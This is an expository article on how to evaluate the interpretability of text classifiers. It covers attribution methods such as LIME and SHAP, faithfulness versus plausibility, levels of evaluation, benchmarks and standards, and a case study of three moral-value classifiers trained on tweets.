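# Evaluating the interpretability of text classifiers without a standard procedure

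## What an interpretable text classifier is, and why no test of it is standard

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns one or more labels to a piece of text, usually with a score for each. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are the models that sort film reviews into positive and negative or flag hateful posts. Social scientists use them to count moral language in collections of tweets too large for anyone to read. Many of these models are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given text got its label. Researchers have therefore developed methods to explain the labels. Because these explanations can be wrong, researchers have also developed ways to test them, but they have not agreed on a standard test.

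### From a sentence to label scores

Suppose we give the sentence "Our own senator cheated us" to a classifier with three moral labels: cheating, betrayal and harm. The classifier first splits the text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector. Layers of arithmetic then combine the vectors, so that the numbers for "cheated" depend on the words around it. A final layer turns the result into one raw score per label. In this invented example, the raw scores are 2 for cheating, 1 for betrayal and −2 for harm.

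A single-label classifier returns only one label. It raises the constant e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total (the softmax function). This gives 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, which add up to one, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score, cheating. A multi-label classifier puts each raw score z through the function 1/(1 + e^−z) separately, which gives 0.88, 0.73 and 0.12. These scores need not add up to one, and the classifier returns every label above a threshold, often 0.5, so here it returns both cheating and betrayal. ISO/IEC (2025), a specification on explainability from two international standards bodies, covers both cases by defining a classification model as one whose output is "one or more classes".

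The difference affects how a prediction is explained. In the multi-label case there are two decisions to explain, and "cheated" may account for the first and "our own" for the second. In the single-label case, a word can raise the final score for cheating just by lowering the raw score for betrayal.

### Interpretability and the kinds of explanation

A widely used definition from the computer scientist Tim Miller describes interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. Most of the difficulty in testing comes from having to account for both the person's understanding and the actual cause of the decision.

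A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why this tweet was labelled "cheating". A global explanation covers the classifier's behaviour as a whole, for instance by listing the words that generally push texts towards "cheating". Some models need no separate explanation method, at least in principle. A simple logistic regression gives every word in its vocabulary a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in the text. The full list of weights is a global explanation, and the weights of the five words in the example sentence are a local one. For a large neural network, researchers usually compute a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training for a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable.

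Researchers disagree about how far to trust explanations from self-explaining models. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat these explanations as fully accurate by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it, and that such models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Yang and colleagues seem right about the logistic regression, because its weights are the whole computation. But their category also includes attention weights, which are only one part of a much longer computation, so explanations based on them do need checking. Even a perfectly accurate explanation can be too long to grasp, since no one can hold a list of 20,000 word weights in mind.

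### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose most of the training tweets that mentioned a senator had the label "cheating", and the network learned to rely on "senator" and hardly at all on "cheated". An explanation of the example that highlights "cheated" would be false, but almost any reader would accept it. If the explanation highlighted "senator" instead, most readers would think the explanation method had malfunctioned, even though it would be correct.

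In the standard terms, which Jacovi and Goldberg use, these explanations have plausibility but lack faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process the model followed. Other authors use different names for roughly the same pair. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish explanations that are "meaningful" to their audience from those with "explanation accuracy". They add that explanation accuracy is distinct from getting the decision right. An explanation can be faithful even when the label is wrong, and such explanations are the most useful kind for someone debugging a classifier.

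Confusing the two properties can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached that prediction. They regard this as possibly the worst outcome, presumably worse than a bad explanation that the judge can recognize as bad.

They also use an imaginary system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier reached its predictions.

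### How the common methods work

The methods that later comparisons rely on all give each word a number for its influence on a label, which makes them feature attributions.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works on any classifier that can be queried. It makes many variants of the text by deleting words at random ("Our senator cheated", "own senator us") and collects the classifier's score for each. It then fits a small linear model that predicts those scores from which words are present, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The coefficient of each word is its reported influence. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022), in *Interpretation Quality Score for Measuring the Quality of Interpretability Methods*, used 3,000 variants per text. Variants such as "own senator us" don't resemble real tweets, so the classifier's scores for them may be a poor guide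 to how it handles real ones. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this weakness. The attackers wrapped a classifier in code that left its decisions on real data alone but changed them on slightly altered inputs, so LIME explained behaviour that real cases never triggered.

**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The words are the players and the label's score is the payoff. In a text of n words, word i receives

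φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. The formula gives the average change in the score when word i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time.

Two words are enough to see it work. Let the text be "Not fair", the label cheating, and the scores as follows (again invented).

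| Words present | Score for cheating |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 |
| "not" | 0.20 |
| "fair" | 0.05 |
| both | 0.80 |

"Not" adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.75 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.425. "Fair" subtracts 0.05 if it comes first and adds 0.60 if it comes second, so its value is 0.275. The two values add up to 0.70, exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.80. "Fair" gets a positive value even though it lowers the score on its own, because the evidence for cheating comes from the two words together.

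A tweet of twenty words has over a million subsets, so in practice software estimates the values. Kernel SHAP, a common version, uses a regression much like LIME's. A deeper difficulty is deciding what it means for a word to be absent. One can delete the word, replace it with a neutral token, or average over substitutes. Suppose replacing "not" with a neutral token gives a score of 0.30, where deleting it gave 0.05, and the other three scores stay the same. "Not" now gets 0.30 and "fair" gets 0.40, which reverses their ranking even though the classifier and the text are the same. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the choice of v is often the most consequential one in this family.

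**Gradient methods** use the network's internal computations. A gradient measures how fast the label's score changes when the numbers in a word's vector change very slightly. The simplest method, saliency, reports the size of that gradient for each word, and a variant multiplies the gradient by the vector itself. Both are quick, but they measure only the effect of tiny changes to the input. A score already close to its maximum may barely change when the word that raised it is altered slightly. Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the gradients at small steps between a neutral baseline, often a vector of zeros, and the real input. It multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline, and the resulting numbers sum to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's score. A different baseline gives different numbers. DeepLIFT, a related method,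 also compares the input with a baseline, but it passes differences in activation back through the network.

**Attention weights** are numbers that the network itself computes as it processes a text. In a transformer, the design behind most recent language models, each token updates its vector by drawing on the vectors of the tokens in the text, in proportions that sum to one. These proportions are the attention weights. A large weight on a word does not necessarily show that the word mattered, because a transformer repeats the operation over many layers, and after the first layer the vector at "cheated" already contains information from neighbouring tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how attention, which many had taken to be inherently interpretable, came under doubt. In one of the studies they discuss, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models that imitated the original model's predictions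 while producing different attention maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some attention explanations carry useful information about a model.

These methods can produce contradictory results. Xie and colleagues ran six of them on a film review that a model had labelled negative: "a substantial arc of change that doesn't produce any real transformation". DeepLIFT and the gradient-times-input method assigned the word "arc" a strong positive contribution, while a third gradient method, Guided Backpropagation, assigned it a strong negative one. LIME assigned it a weaker positive contribution, Kernel SHAP a weaker negative one, and Integrated Gradients none.

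Sarpong and Commey trace many such conflicts to the choices built into each method about absence, baselines and neighbourhoods, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. In their view, asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. This is slightly overstated when an evaluator has a practical question, such as whether a classifier would still work if senators stopped appearing in the tweets, because the answer can favour one set of assumptions over another.

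### Why no test has become standard

Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its labels with labels that people assigned. They can do this even for moral labels, although people disagree about them. Explanations have no comparable reference answers because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation of it was faithful would not need the explanation. Researchers can ask annotators to mark the important words, but this records what people would rely on, so it provides a standard for plausibility rather than faithfulness. Researchers can know what the classifier relied on only in special cases, such as when they planted the cue themselves.

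Everyone else has to test indirectly, and every indirect test relies on an assumption about how models reason. Jacovi and Goldberg find three such assumptions in the literature, without endorsing them. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is false if "senator" and "cheated" always occur together in the test tweets, because one model can use the first word and another the second, and both can make the same predictions. The second is that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third is that some words matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Tests that delete words and measure the change in the score depend on this third assumption, but the words in "Not fair" don't contribute independently.

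Because an explanation simplifies the model, there is nearly always some input on which the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think that no method will be strictly faithful, and they propose judging faithfulness by degree, perhaps within a particular task or a region of similar texts. This seems right, but it leaves open how much faithfulness is enough, which they pose as a challenge for the field.

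Interpretability is also hard to test because the word has several meanings. Xie and colleagues call it a catch-all, and they list authors who take it to mean that people can reproduce the model's outputs, that they find the explanation convincing, that they understand it, or that they trust it. These properties do not always occur together. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment in which people simulated a less transparent model better than a more transparent one, possibly because the more transparent one gave them too much to take in. Xie and colleagues propose a single score that combines plausibility, simplicity and how well people reproduce the model's output. The evaluator sets the weights, so two evaluators can rank the same methods differently. The score also does not include a test that changes the text to see whether the classifier relied on the words an explanation identifies.

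People also need different kinds of explanation. Yang and colleagues contrast the engineers of a self-driving car, who may want an elaborate explanation, with its drivers, who have no time for one. For a moral classifier, the contrast might be between a researcher who needs to know whether a million labels depend on the names of politicians and a moderator deciding about one post. The ISO/IEC specification allows an explanation for an end user, such as a loan applicant, to favour what the person can understand and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge gives reason for caution about this, at least where the recipient takes the explanation for a true account.

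### Shared tools and official standards

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a free Python toolkit that makes it easier to run many tests at once on transformer classifiers. The toolkit includes eight attribution methods, among them LIME, SHAP and five gradient-based ones, and nine measures, of which four assess faithfulness, three plausibility and two conciseness. It also includes three collections of texts in which people have marked the words that justify the label: 2,000 film reviews, about 20,000 social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, and about 549,000 sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other. All three collections assign one label per item, so anyone studying a multi-label moral classifier has to supply suitable data.

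When Dhaini and colleagues applied EvalxNLP to a sentiment classifier on the film reviews, DeepLIFT did best overall on faithfulness, SHAP on plausibility and Integrated Gradients on conciseness. They conclude that users must choose a method by the property they care about most, and they state that no consensus exists on how to evaluate explanations. They also dropped the deletion-based faithfulness scores of an earlier toolkit, ferret, citing research that had shown them to be inaccurate, so even the toolkits differ in what they measure. Twenty people tried EvalxNLP and rated it above 3 out of 5 on every criterion, but they were rating the software, and their ratings don't show whether using it helped anyone understand a classifier better.

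None of the main standards documents from ISO/IEC, IEEE or NIST includes, in its stated scope, a test that a text classifier must pass. The most developed is ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025. It defines terms, describes the aims of different users, and catalogues methods by properties such as scope, depth and form. It is meant to guide readers on which approaches suit which aims. It has a clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, but its contents list no procedure specific to text classification.

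IEEE, the engineering association, has published one document on explainability and is developing another. The published guide, number 2894 (IEEE, 2024), offers "measurable solutions" for evaluating explainability, and its listed topics include performance evaluation. IEEE guides suggest practices but do not require them. The document in development, *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, may provide something closer to a pass mark. It would set mandatory requirements for calling a system explainable and distinguish partial from full explainability. IEEE authorised the project in November 2025 and was still working on it in June 2026.

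In 2021 Phillips and colleagues at NIST, the US measurement institute, surveyed many ways of measuring explanations and observed that researchers were still developing metrics for explanation accuracy. NIST's more recent work on evaluating AI systems in general moves away from fixed procedures. In July 2026 NIST described a planned draft standard on AI testing as a general framework that "will not focus on specific TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), open for comment until October, sets out four stages for an organisation to design an assessment around its own objectives.

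## Choosing the claim to be tested

No experiment can answer the question "Is this classifier interpretable?" as it stands, because a classifier may be interpretable in one sense of the word but not in another. An evaluator has to replace the question with a claim that could turn out to be false. That claim determines much of the rest of the study, including whether it needs human participants.

### A claim that can fail

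Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, strengthen a vague claim step by step. They start with the claim that feature-selective neurons, which respond to one kind of thing such as curves, are the foundation of how a network functions. No result could contradict this, since "foundation" has no definite meaning here. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist. That could be false, but finding them would show little, because they might do nothing important. An even better version predicts that switching them off lowers the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts where accuracy should fall (on round objects, if the neurons respond to curves) and by how much, and contrasts this with the rival hypothesis that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons.

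The same steps work for a text classifier. No test could disprove "The labels are understandable." "LIME highlights moral words" can be tested, but confirming it wouldn't show whether the classifier used those words. "Deleting the highlighted words lowers the score" is better, although deleting almost any words might do that. A stronger claim is that, in at least 80% of tweets, deleting the three words LIME ranks highest lowers the score for cheating more than deleting three random words does. If the classifier relies on politicians' names instead, deleting the names should lower the score more.

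The comparison with random words matters because an explanation can look right regardless of what the model does. Leavitt and Morcos describe a study in which Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Many of the methods produced nearly the same highlights after the researchers replaced everything the model had learned with random numbers.

### Four claims about one explanation

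Suppose a classifier labels "Our own senator cheated us" as cheating, and the explanation highlights "cheated". People might make any of these claims about explanations of this kind:

- The highlighted words drove the label.
- A user who sees the explanations can predict the classifier's labels.
- A developer who sees them can find the classifier's errors.
- A reader finds them reasonable.

If the classifier relied on "senator", the highlight is plausible but unfaithful. A user may still predict the labels well, as long as most tweets about senators also mention cheating. The developer will miss the fault until the classifier labels a tweet praising a senator as cheating.

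*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) separates formal properties of a model, which researchers can check mathematically or by measurement, from claims about what a person can do with the model, which need user studies. Under this division, the claim about what drove the label is the only one that researchers can test without user studies.

The claim about developers is probably the hardest to support. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a debugging claim is falsifiable only if it specifies a stable cause, the predicted effect of changing that cause, and a criterion for success. In the example, the developer would have to name "senator" as the cause and predict that retraining on tweets about honest senators will remove, say, half of the false "cheating" labels. Pointing to a strange highlight beside a known error is much easier but provides little evidence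 for the claim.

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers usually classify these tests using the three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. The levels differ in who takes part and what the participants do.

**Application-grounded evaluation** has real users do their real task, such as moderators deciding about posts. It tests directly whether the explanations serve their purpose, and Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing them with explanations that people write for one another. But it is slow and expensive, and small departures from the real task can change the result. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, had only three fraud analysts. When they repeated an earlier experiment with a realistic share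 of fraud and measured losses in money, they no longer found the benefit that the earlier study had credited to explanations.

A good result at this level supports a claim about one task and one kind of explanation. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that tagging the harmful parts of a post made professional moderators 7.4% faster. But human annotators supplied the tags, so the result supports a claim about the format of the explanation. It does not show whether any classifier could produce tags that faithfully explain its decisions.

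**Human-grounded evaluation** still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. In forward simulation, they see a text and an explanation and predict the classifier's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say how the text would have to change to produce a different output. In a forced choice, they pick the better of two explanations. These experiments cost less and suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand under time pressure. They do not show that moderators will make better decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that results from a prediction task did not carry over to a decision task that used the same explanations.

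**Functionally-grounded evaluation** does not involve human participants. It scores explanations by a formal measure, such as their length or how much the label's score falls when the highlighted words are removed. It is inexpensive and easy to repeat. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or measure being used, when a method is immature, or when an experiment would be unethical.

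Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels can be read as a ranking from strong evidence to weak for claims about usefulness, but not for the claim that certain words drove the label. A test on the classifier itself, whatever its flaws, checks that claim more directly than a study of moderators, which is a proxy. This is consistent with their rule: "The claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation."

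Researchers often don't follow the rule. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found human studies in 128, or 0.7%. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from leading machine-learning conferences. It found user studies in 11% and claims to test faithfulness in 56%. The two estimates of human studies probably differ so much because Suh and colleagues searched a much broader set of papers and relied on keywords to find the studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44.1% reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

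### Which question the explanation answers

An evaluator also has to decide what the explanation should tell its reader. The XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank lists questions that users might ask about an AI system. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, started with the kinds of question that existing explanation methods could answer and added questions about a system's data, output and performance. They then discussed the list with 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM and added questions from those interviews. The bank therefore reflects what designers reported about users. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used it to study users' needs empirically.

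Shen and Huang (2021), in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, estimated the share of the bank's questions that research on language processing tries to answer. They sorted 218 papers from 2015 to 2020 by the form of explanation each used and matched those forms to the bank's 43 questions. Coverage was highest for questions about why the system did or did not give a particular output (45.14%), followed by how the system works overall (30.31%) and "what if" questions (15.54%). It was far lower for questions about performance (2.03%), output (0.77%) and input data (0.55%).

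These percentages are averages over the questions in a category, and the highest one combines very different scores. "Why this prediction?" scores 74.70%, the combined share of five forms of explanation, with feature attribution alone contributing 43.99 points. "Why P instead of Q?" scores 0.93%, because only three papers used a form that could answer it. For a moral classifier, the first question is why a tweet got the label "cheating", and the second is why it got "cheating" rather than "betrayal". A user may well care more about the second, which a list of words that raised the score for "cheating" does not settle.

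The low figure for data is less worrying than it looks because, as Shen and Huang note, a system's documentation can probably answer several of those questions, such as how large the training sample was. They also acknowledge that the question bank covers AI systems in general and mainly reflects lay users, whereas many of the papers address specialists. The estimates are also ageing. Feature attribution appeared in only 18% of the newer papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, less often than explanations in terms of human concepts and studies of models' internal mechanisms, though those papers were not limited to language.

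The bank is still a useful checklist, and Constantinescu, Liscio and Murukannaiah used its categories to choose their experiments in *Evaluating interpretability of state-of-the-art NLP models for predicting moral values*. But Shen and Huang counted attempts to answer questions, whether or not the answers were correct. For example, LIME produces an answer to "why this prediction?" for every tweet, even when that answer is wrong.

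### Rules for testing faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, by Jacovi and Goldberg, gives practical advice on testing the claim that the highlighted words drove the label. They want every study to name the property it tests, faithfulness or plausibility, and to use a method suited to that property. A test of faithfulness should not ask people to rate explanations. It also should not rely on human answers, because an explanation method has to work on the classifier's mistakes as well as its successes, and human answers bias the test towards what the classifier should have done. They also reject people's performance on a task as evidence of faithfulness.

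People can still take part in the test. Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation, in which participants use an explanation to predict the classifier's label, and researchers compare that prediction with the actual output. Participants give no opinion of the explanation. But most readers could guess "cheating" from "Our own senator cheated us" without any help, so the experiment needs a group that sees no explanation. A correct guess shows only that the person and the classifier reached the same label, perhaps for different reasons.

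Jacovi and Goldberg also consider it unproductive to keep refuting explanation methods with single counterexamples, which is one reason they want faithfulness judged by degree. But if any amount of faithfulness counts as partial success, the claim can no longer fail. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the texts and the pass mark before running the test, as in the earlier example of 80% of tweets. A single pass mark may not suit every use, because a researcher who wants a rough list of influential words can tolerate more error than a moderator who has to justify removing a post.

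### Benchmarks tied to real uses

Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, propose that the shared benchmarks used to compare classifiers should also evaluate their explanations. In the short term, annotators would mark or write a reason for each label, and the benchmark would score a classifier's explanations by their overlap with the human ones. They argue that a classifier that can explain its labels is less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the data.

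Schlegel and colleagues recognize that overlap measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness or usefulness. For the longer term, they suggest three substitutes for costly experiments with users. One is a game in which people look for texts that the system explains badly. Another is an automatic measure trained on human judgements of explanations. The third is a test on social media, where researchers could post explanations of why certain tweets are misleading and see how often people share the explanations, or whether the original claims spread less.

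They acknowledge that a trained measure might itself pick up accidental patterns, and that incorrect explanations posted in public could do harm. They also suggest training a measure of faithfulness on human judgements, which has a more basic problem. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't judge faithfulness, such a measure would learn plausibility instead. Shares and votes have a similar weakness, since people can also find a false explanation persuasive.

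Suitable data are also scarce. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 datasets used in research on explaining language models. Of these, 23 lacked a real application with realistic inputs. Seventeen had both and were hard enough for people to benefit from help, but only four of those involved more than a low risk and had no quality problems. Tweets would be unlikely to meet this standard, because people can read one in seconds. A social scientist needs the classifier for a million tweets, so a realistic test would probably concern conclusions about the whole collection.

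Moshkovitz and colleagues oppose a universal benchmark. They would treat each automatic measure as a hypothesis and use it for a task only after checking that it tracks how well people perform that task. This keeps much of the appeal of Schlegel and colleagues' proposal but requires a separate check for every use.

### Matching claims to tests

Ratings of explanations are the evidence most easily misused, because they can test only the claim that readers find an explanation reasonable. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that users' ratings did not appear to predict whether explanations helped them simulate a model. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision task, people recognized the AI's errors better with one kind of explanation but preferred and trusted the other.

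| Claim | Test that could refute it | Evidence that cannot refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The highlighted words drove the label | Delete or replace them. The claim is in trouble if the score falls no more than it does for random words. | Readers' opinions, overlap with words people marked, or users' success at a task |
| A user can predict the classifier | Ask people to predict its labels on new texts. The claim fails if those with explanations do no better than those without. | Ratings of the explanations, or scores from word-removal tests |
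| A developer can find its errors | Give developers a classifier with known faults. The claim fails if explanations do not help them find more faults, or if their repairs do not have the predicted effect. | Explanations picked out after the error was known, or overall accuracy |
| A reader finds the explanation reasonable | Ask readers to rate it alongside random highlights, without saying which is which. The claim fails if it rates no higher. | Word-removal tests, or the classifier's accuracy |

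## A worked case: three classifiers of moral values

In 2021 Constantinescu and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology set out to evaluate how interpretable three classifiers of moral values were. They found no agreed method, so they designed five experiments around the categories of the XAI Question Bank. The study was Constantinescu's bachelor thesis, with the two colleagues as mentors, and it would be unfair to hold it to the standard of a large research project. But it uses most of the evidence that an evaluator without a standard procedure would try first. It concludes that BERT, the most accurate classifier, was also the most interpretable, which many readers would find natural. The experiments support the claim about accuracy much better than the claim about interpretability.

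### Moral foundations and the tweets

The classifiers' labels come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory on which people's moral concerns fall into several distinct groups and don't all derive from one basic value. Each group, or foundation, pairs a virtue with a vice:

- **Care and harm:** kindness towards others, and hurting them.
- **Fairness and cheating:** justice and equality, and exploiting people.
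- **Loyalty and betrayal:** standing by one's group, and abandoning it.
- **Authority and subversion:** respect for leaders, law and tradition, and defiance of them.
- **Purity and degradation:** keeping the body or sacred things clean, and contaminating them.

Fu and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Less Is Moral* that a later extension adds liberty and oppression. The Delft classifiers use the original five pairs and a "non-moral" label, which makes eleven labels in all.

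The tweets come from a corpus of 35,108 that Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues assembled in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*. It covers seven domains: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, and a collection of hateful and offensive tweets. Moral language was too rare for purely random sampling, so in each domain the researchers measured how close every tweet was in meaning to a few seed words for each virtue and vice. They took the 500 closest tweets for each virtue and vice, plus 500 whose scores were near zero. The corpus therefore probably contains more openly moral vocabulary than Twitter at large, which favours classifiers that work by spotting words and makes explanations more likely to highlight moral words.

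At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet. Hoover and colleagues report 13 annotators, all undergraduates and ten of them liberal to some degree, although Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, count 23 in the corpus. Annotators had instructions to rely mainly on explicit signals and limit their guesses about what an author meant, but they could still easily disagree. Hoover and colleagues give the example "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible", which a reader might label as cheating after imagining a secular liberal author, or as degradation after imagining a conservative Christian. Agreement was measured with kappa, a statistic that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.27 overall and between 0.16 and 0.38 in the individual domains. It tends to be low when labels are rare,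 and agreement on most individual labels looked much better after an adjustment for this.

To get one set of labels per tweet, Constantinescu and colleagues followed Hoover and colleagues in using a "majority vote", which required only half the annotators to agree. If two annotators chose "harm" and two chose "non-moral", the tweet received both labels. In the election tweets, 61% of the moral labels that came from an even number of annotators were ties. If no label reached half, Constantinescu and colleagues labelled the tweet "non-moral". A tweet that three annotators labelled "cheating", "harm" and "betrayal" could therefore end up as "non-moral", even though all three saw something moral in it. About 52% of the tweets carried the "non-moral" label.

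### Performance and input data

The three classifiers differ mainly in how they use word order. LSTM, an older kind of neural network, reads the words one after another and carries information forward. FastText combines all the words' vectors and largely ignores their order, which makes it very quick to train. BERT is a transformer with 110 million parameters, and its vector for each word depends on the words on both sides. Its developers had already trained it on general text, so the Delft team only had to fine-tune it, that is, continue training it on the labelled tweets. They tested each classifier by ten-fold cross-validation, holding out a different tenth of the data in each of ten rounds.

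The first experiment measured performance with precision, recall and F1. For subversion, precision is the share of the classifier's "subversion" labels that match the annotators' labels, and recall is the share of the annotators' "subversion" labels that the classifier finds. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. The LSTM had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.10 on subversion, so its F1 was 0.17. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the eleven labels, which keeps the large non-moral class from dominating. The second experiment examined the input data, mainly by counting how often each label occurs. The table combines results from both experiments.

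| Label | Share of tweets | LSTM F1 | FastText F1 | BERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 7.3% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Harm | 11.4% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Fairness | 6.6% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Cheating | 10.7% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Loyalty | 6.1% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Betrayal | 4.3% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Authority | 4.5% | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Subversion | 6.2% | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
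| Purity | 2.5% | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Degradation | 4.5% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Non-moral | 52.3% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Macro average | | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The ranking looks reliable because a fellow student got the same one. Geadău, Murukannaiah and Liscio trained the same three kinds of model on the same corpus in *Performance analysis of the state-of-the-art NLP models for predicting moral values* and reported scores of 0.47, 0.51 and 0.60. The exact scores are less dependable, because BERT scored zero on five of the eleven labels in a round that Geadău and colleagues picked at random.

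Because the labels are imbalanced, anyone using these classifiers should expect them to miss rare labels more often. Constantinescu and colleagues attribute the weak scores on subversion, purity and betrayal to rarity, but that can't be the whole explanation. Loyalty is about as rare as subversion, yet BERT scored 0.72 on loyalty and 0.50 on subversion. The lists of frequent words in the thesis suggest another reason. Loyalty tweets often contain "solidarity" and "patriot", while common words in subversion tweets include "people", "police" and "law", which also appear under several other labels. Geadău and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by discarding most of the non-moral tweets, but this made BERT and FastText worse (FastText fell from 0.51 to 0.39).

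#MeToo supplied about 14% of the tweets but 22% of the errors. The Delft explanation is that subversion and degradation are common there and rare elsewhere. Disagreement among the annotators may matter as well: kappa was 0.21 for #MeToo and 0.38 for Black Lives Matter, which contributed only 11% of BERT's errors although it makes up 15% of the corpus.

The counts of conflicting labels are among the study's most useful results because they cover a whole test set of about 3,500 tweets. The classifiers hardly ever predicted a virtue together with its opposite vice. They much more often predicted "non-moral" together with a moral label, which happened 94 times for BERT, 235 for LSTM and 400 for FastText. Tied votes among annotators had put the same contradiction into 3.5% of the corpus. That rate would be about 120 tweets in a test set of this size, so the contradiction was slightly less common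 in BERT's predictions than in the annotators' labels. It persisted after the researchers removed the tweets with contradictory annotations, and they suspect the large number of non-moral tweets is the cause.

The cut-offs may also explain some of the difference in contradictions. The Delft team had FastText return every label that scored above 0.25, LSTM every label above 0.4, and BERT every label above 0.5. A lower cut-off lets more labels through, and FastText produced the most contradictions, followed by LSTM and then BERT. Part of BERT's apparent consistency could therefore come from the cut-off the researchers chose.

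All three classifiers also did poorly on tweets with more than one label. They predicted the right number of labels for about 84% of the tweets with one label, about 15% of those with two, and under 5% of those with three. Since 85% of the corpus has a single label, this weakness barely shows in an overall score.

### Plots, highlights and edited sentences

The third experiment plotted the classifiers' vectors, reduced to two or three dimensions. In the plot for LSTM, which starts from pretrained GloVe word vectors, the most frequent words of the different labels were mixed together. FastText's words formed clearer groups, especially for harm, care, fairness and loyalty. BERT's plot showed clusters for most labels but not for subversion, purity or betrayal, the three on which it scored lowest.

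The researchers took this as a sign that BERT's vectors are more meaningful, but the plots aren't comparable. The GloVe and FastText plots show single words in two dimensions, while BERT's shows 10,000 whole sentences in three. A word like "god", which is frequent under care, loyalty, purity, degradation and non-moral, has only one position in a plot of single words, so it can't appear in every cluster where it belongs. A fairer comparison would plot each classifier's vectors for the same sentences.

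The team used LIME for the fourth experiment, on feature attribution. There were too many explanations to read (35,000), so they picked one representative word for each label from the lists of frequent words and looked at tweets containing it, some with the expected label and some with an unrelated one. LIME usually highlighted several words for BERT and one main word for LSTM. LSTM tended to return the label associated with that word regardless of the rest of the tweet. For instance, it labelled tweets containing "traitor" as degradation even when the annotators had chosen betrayal.

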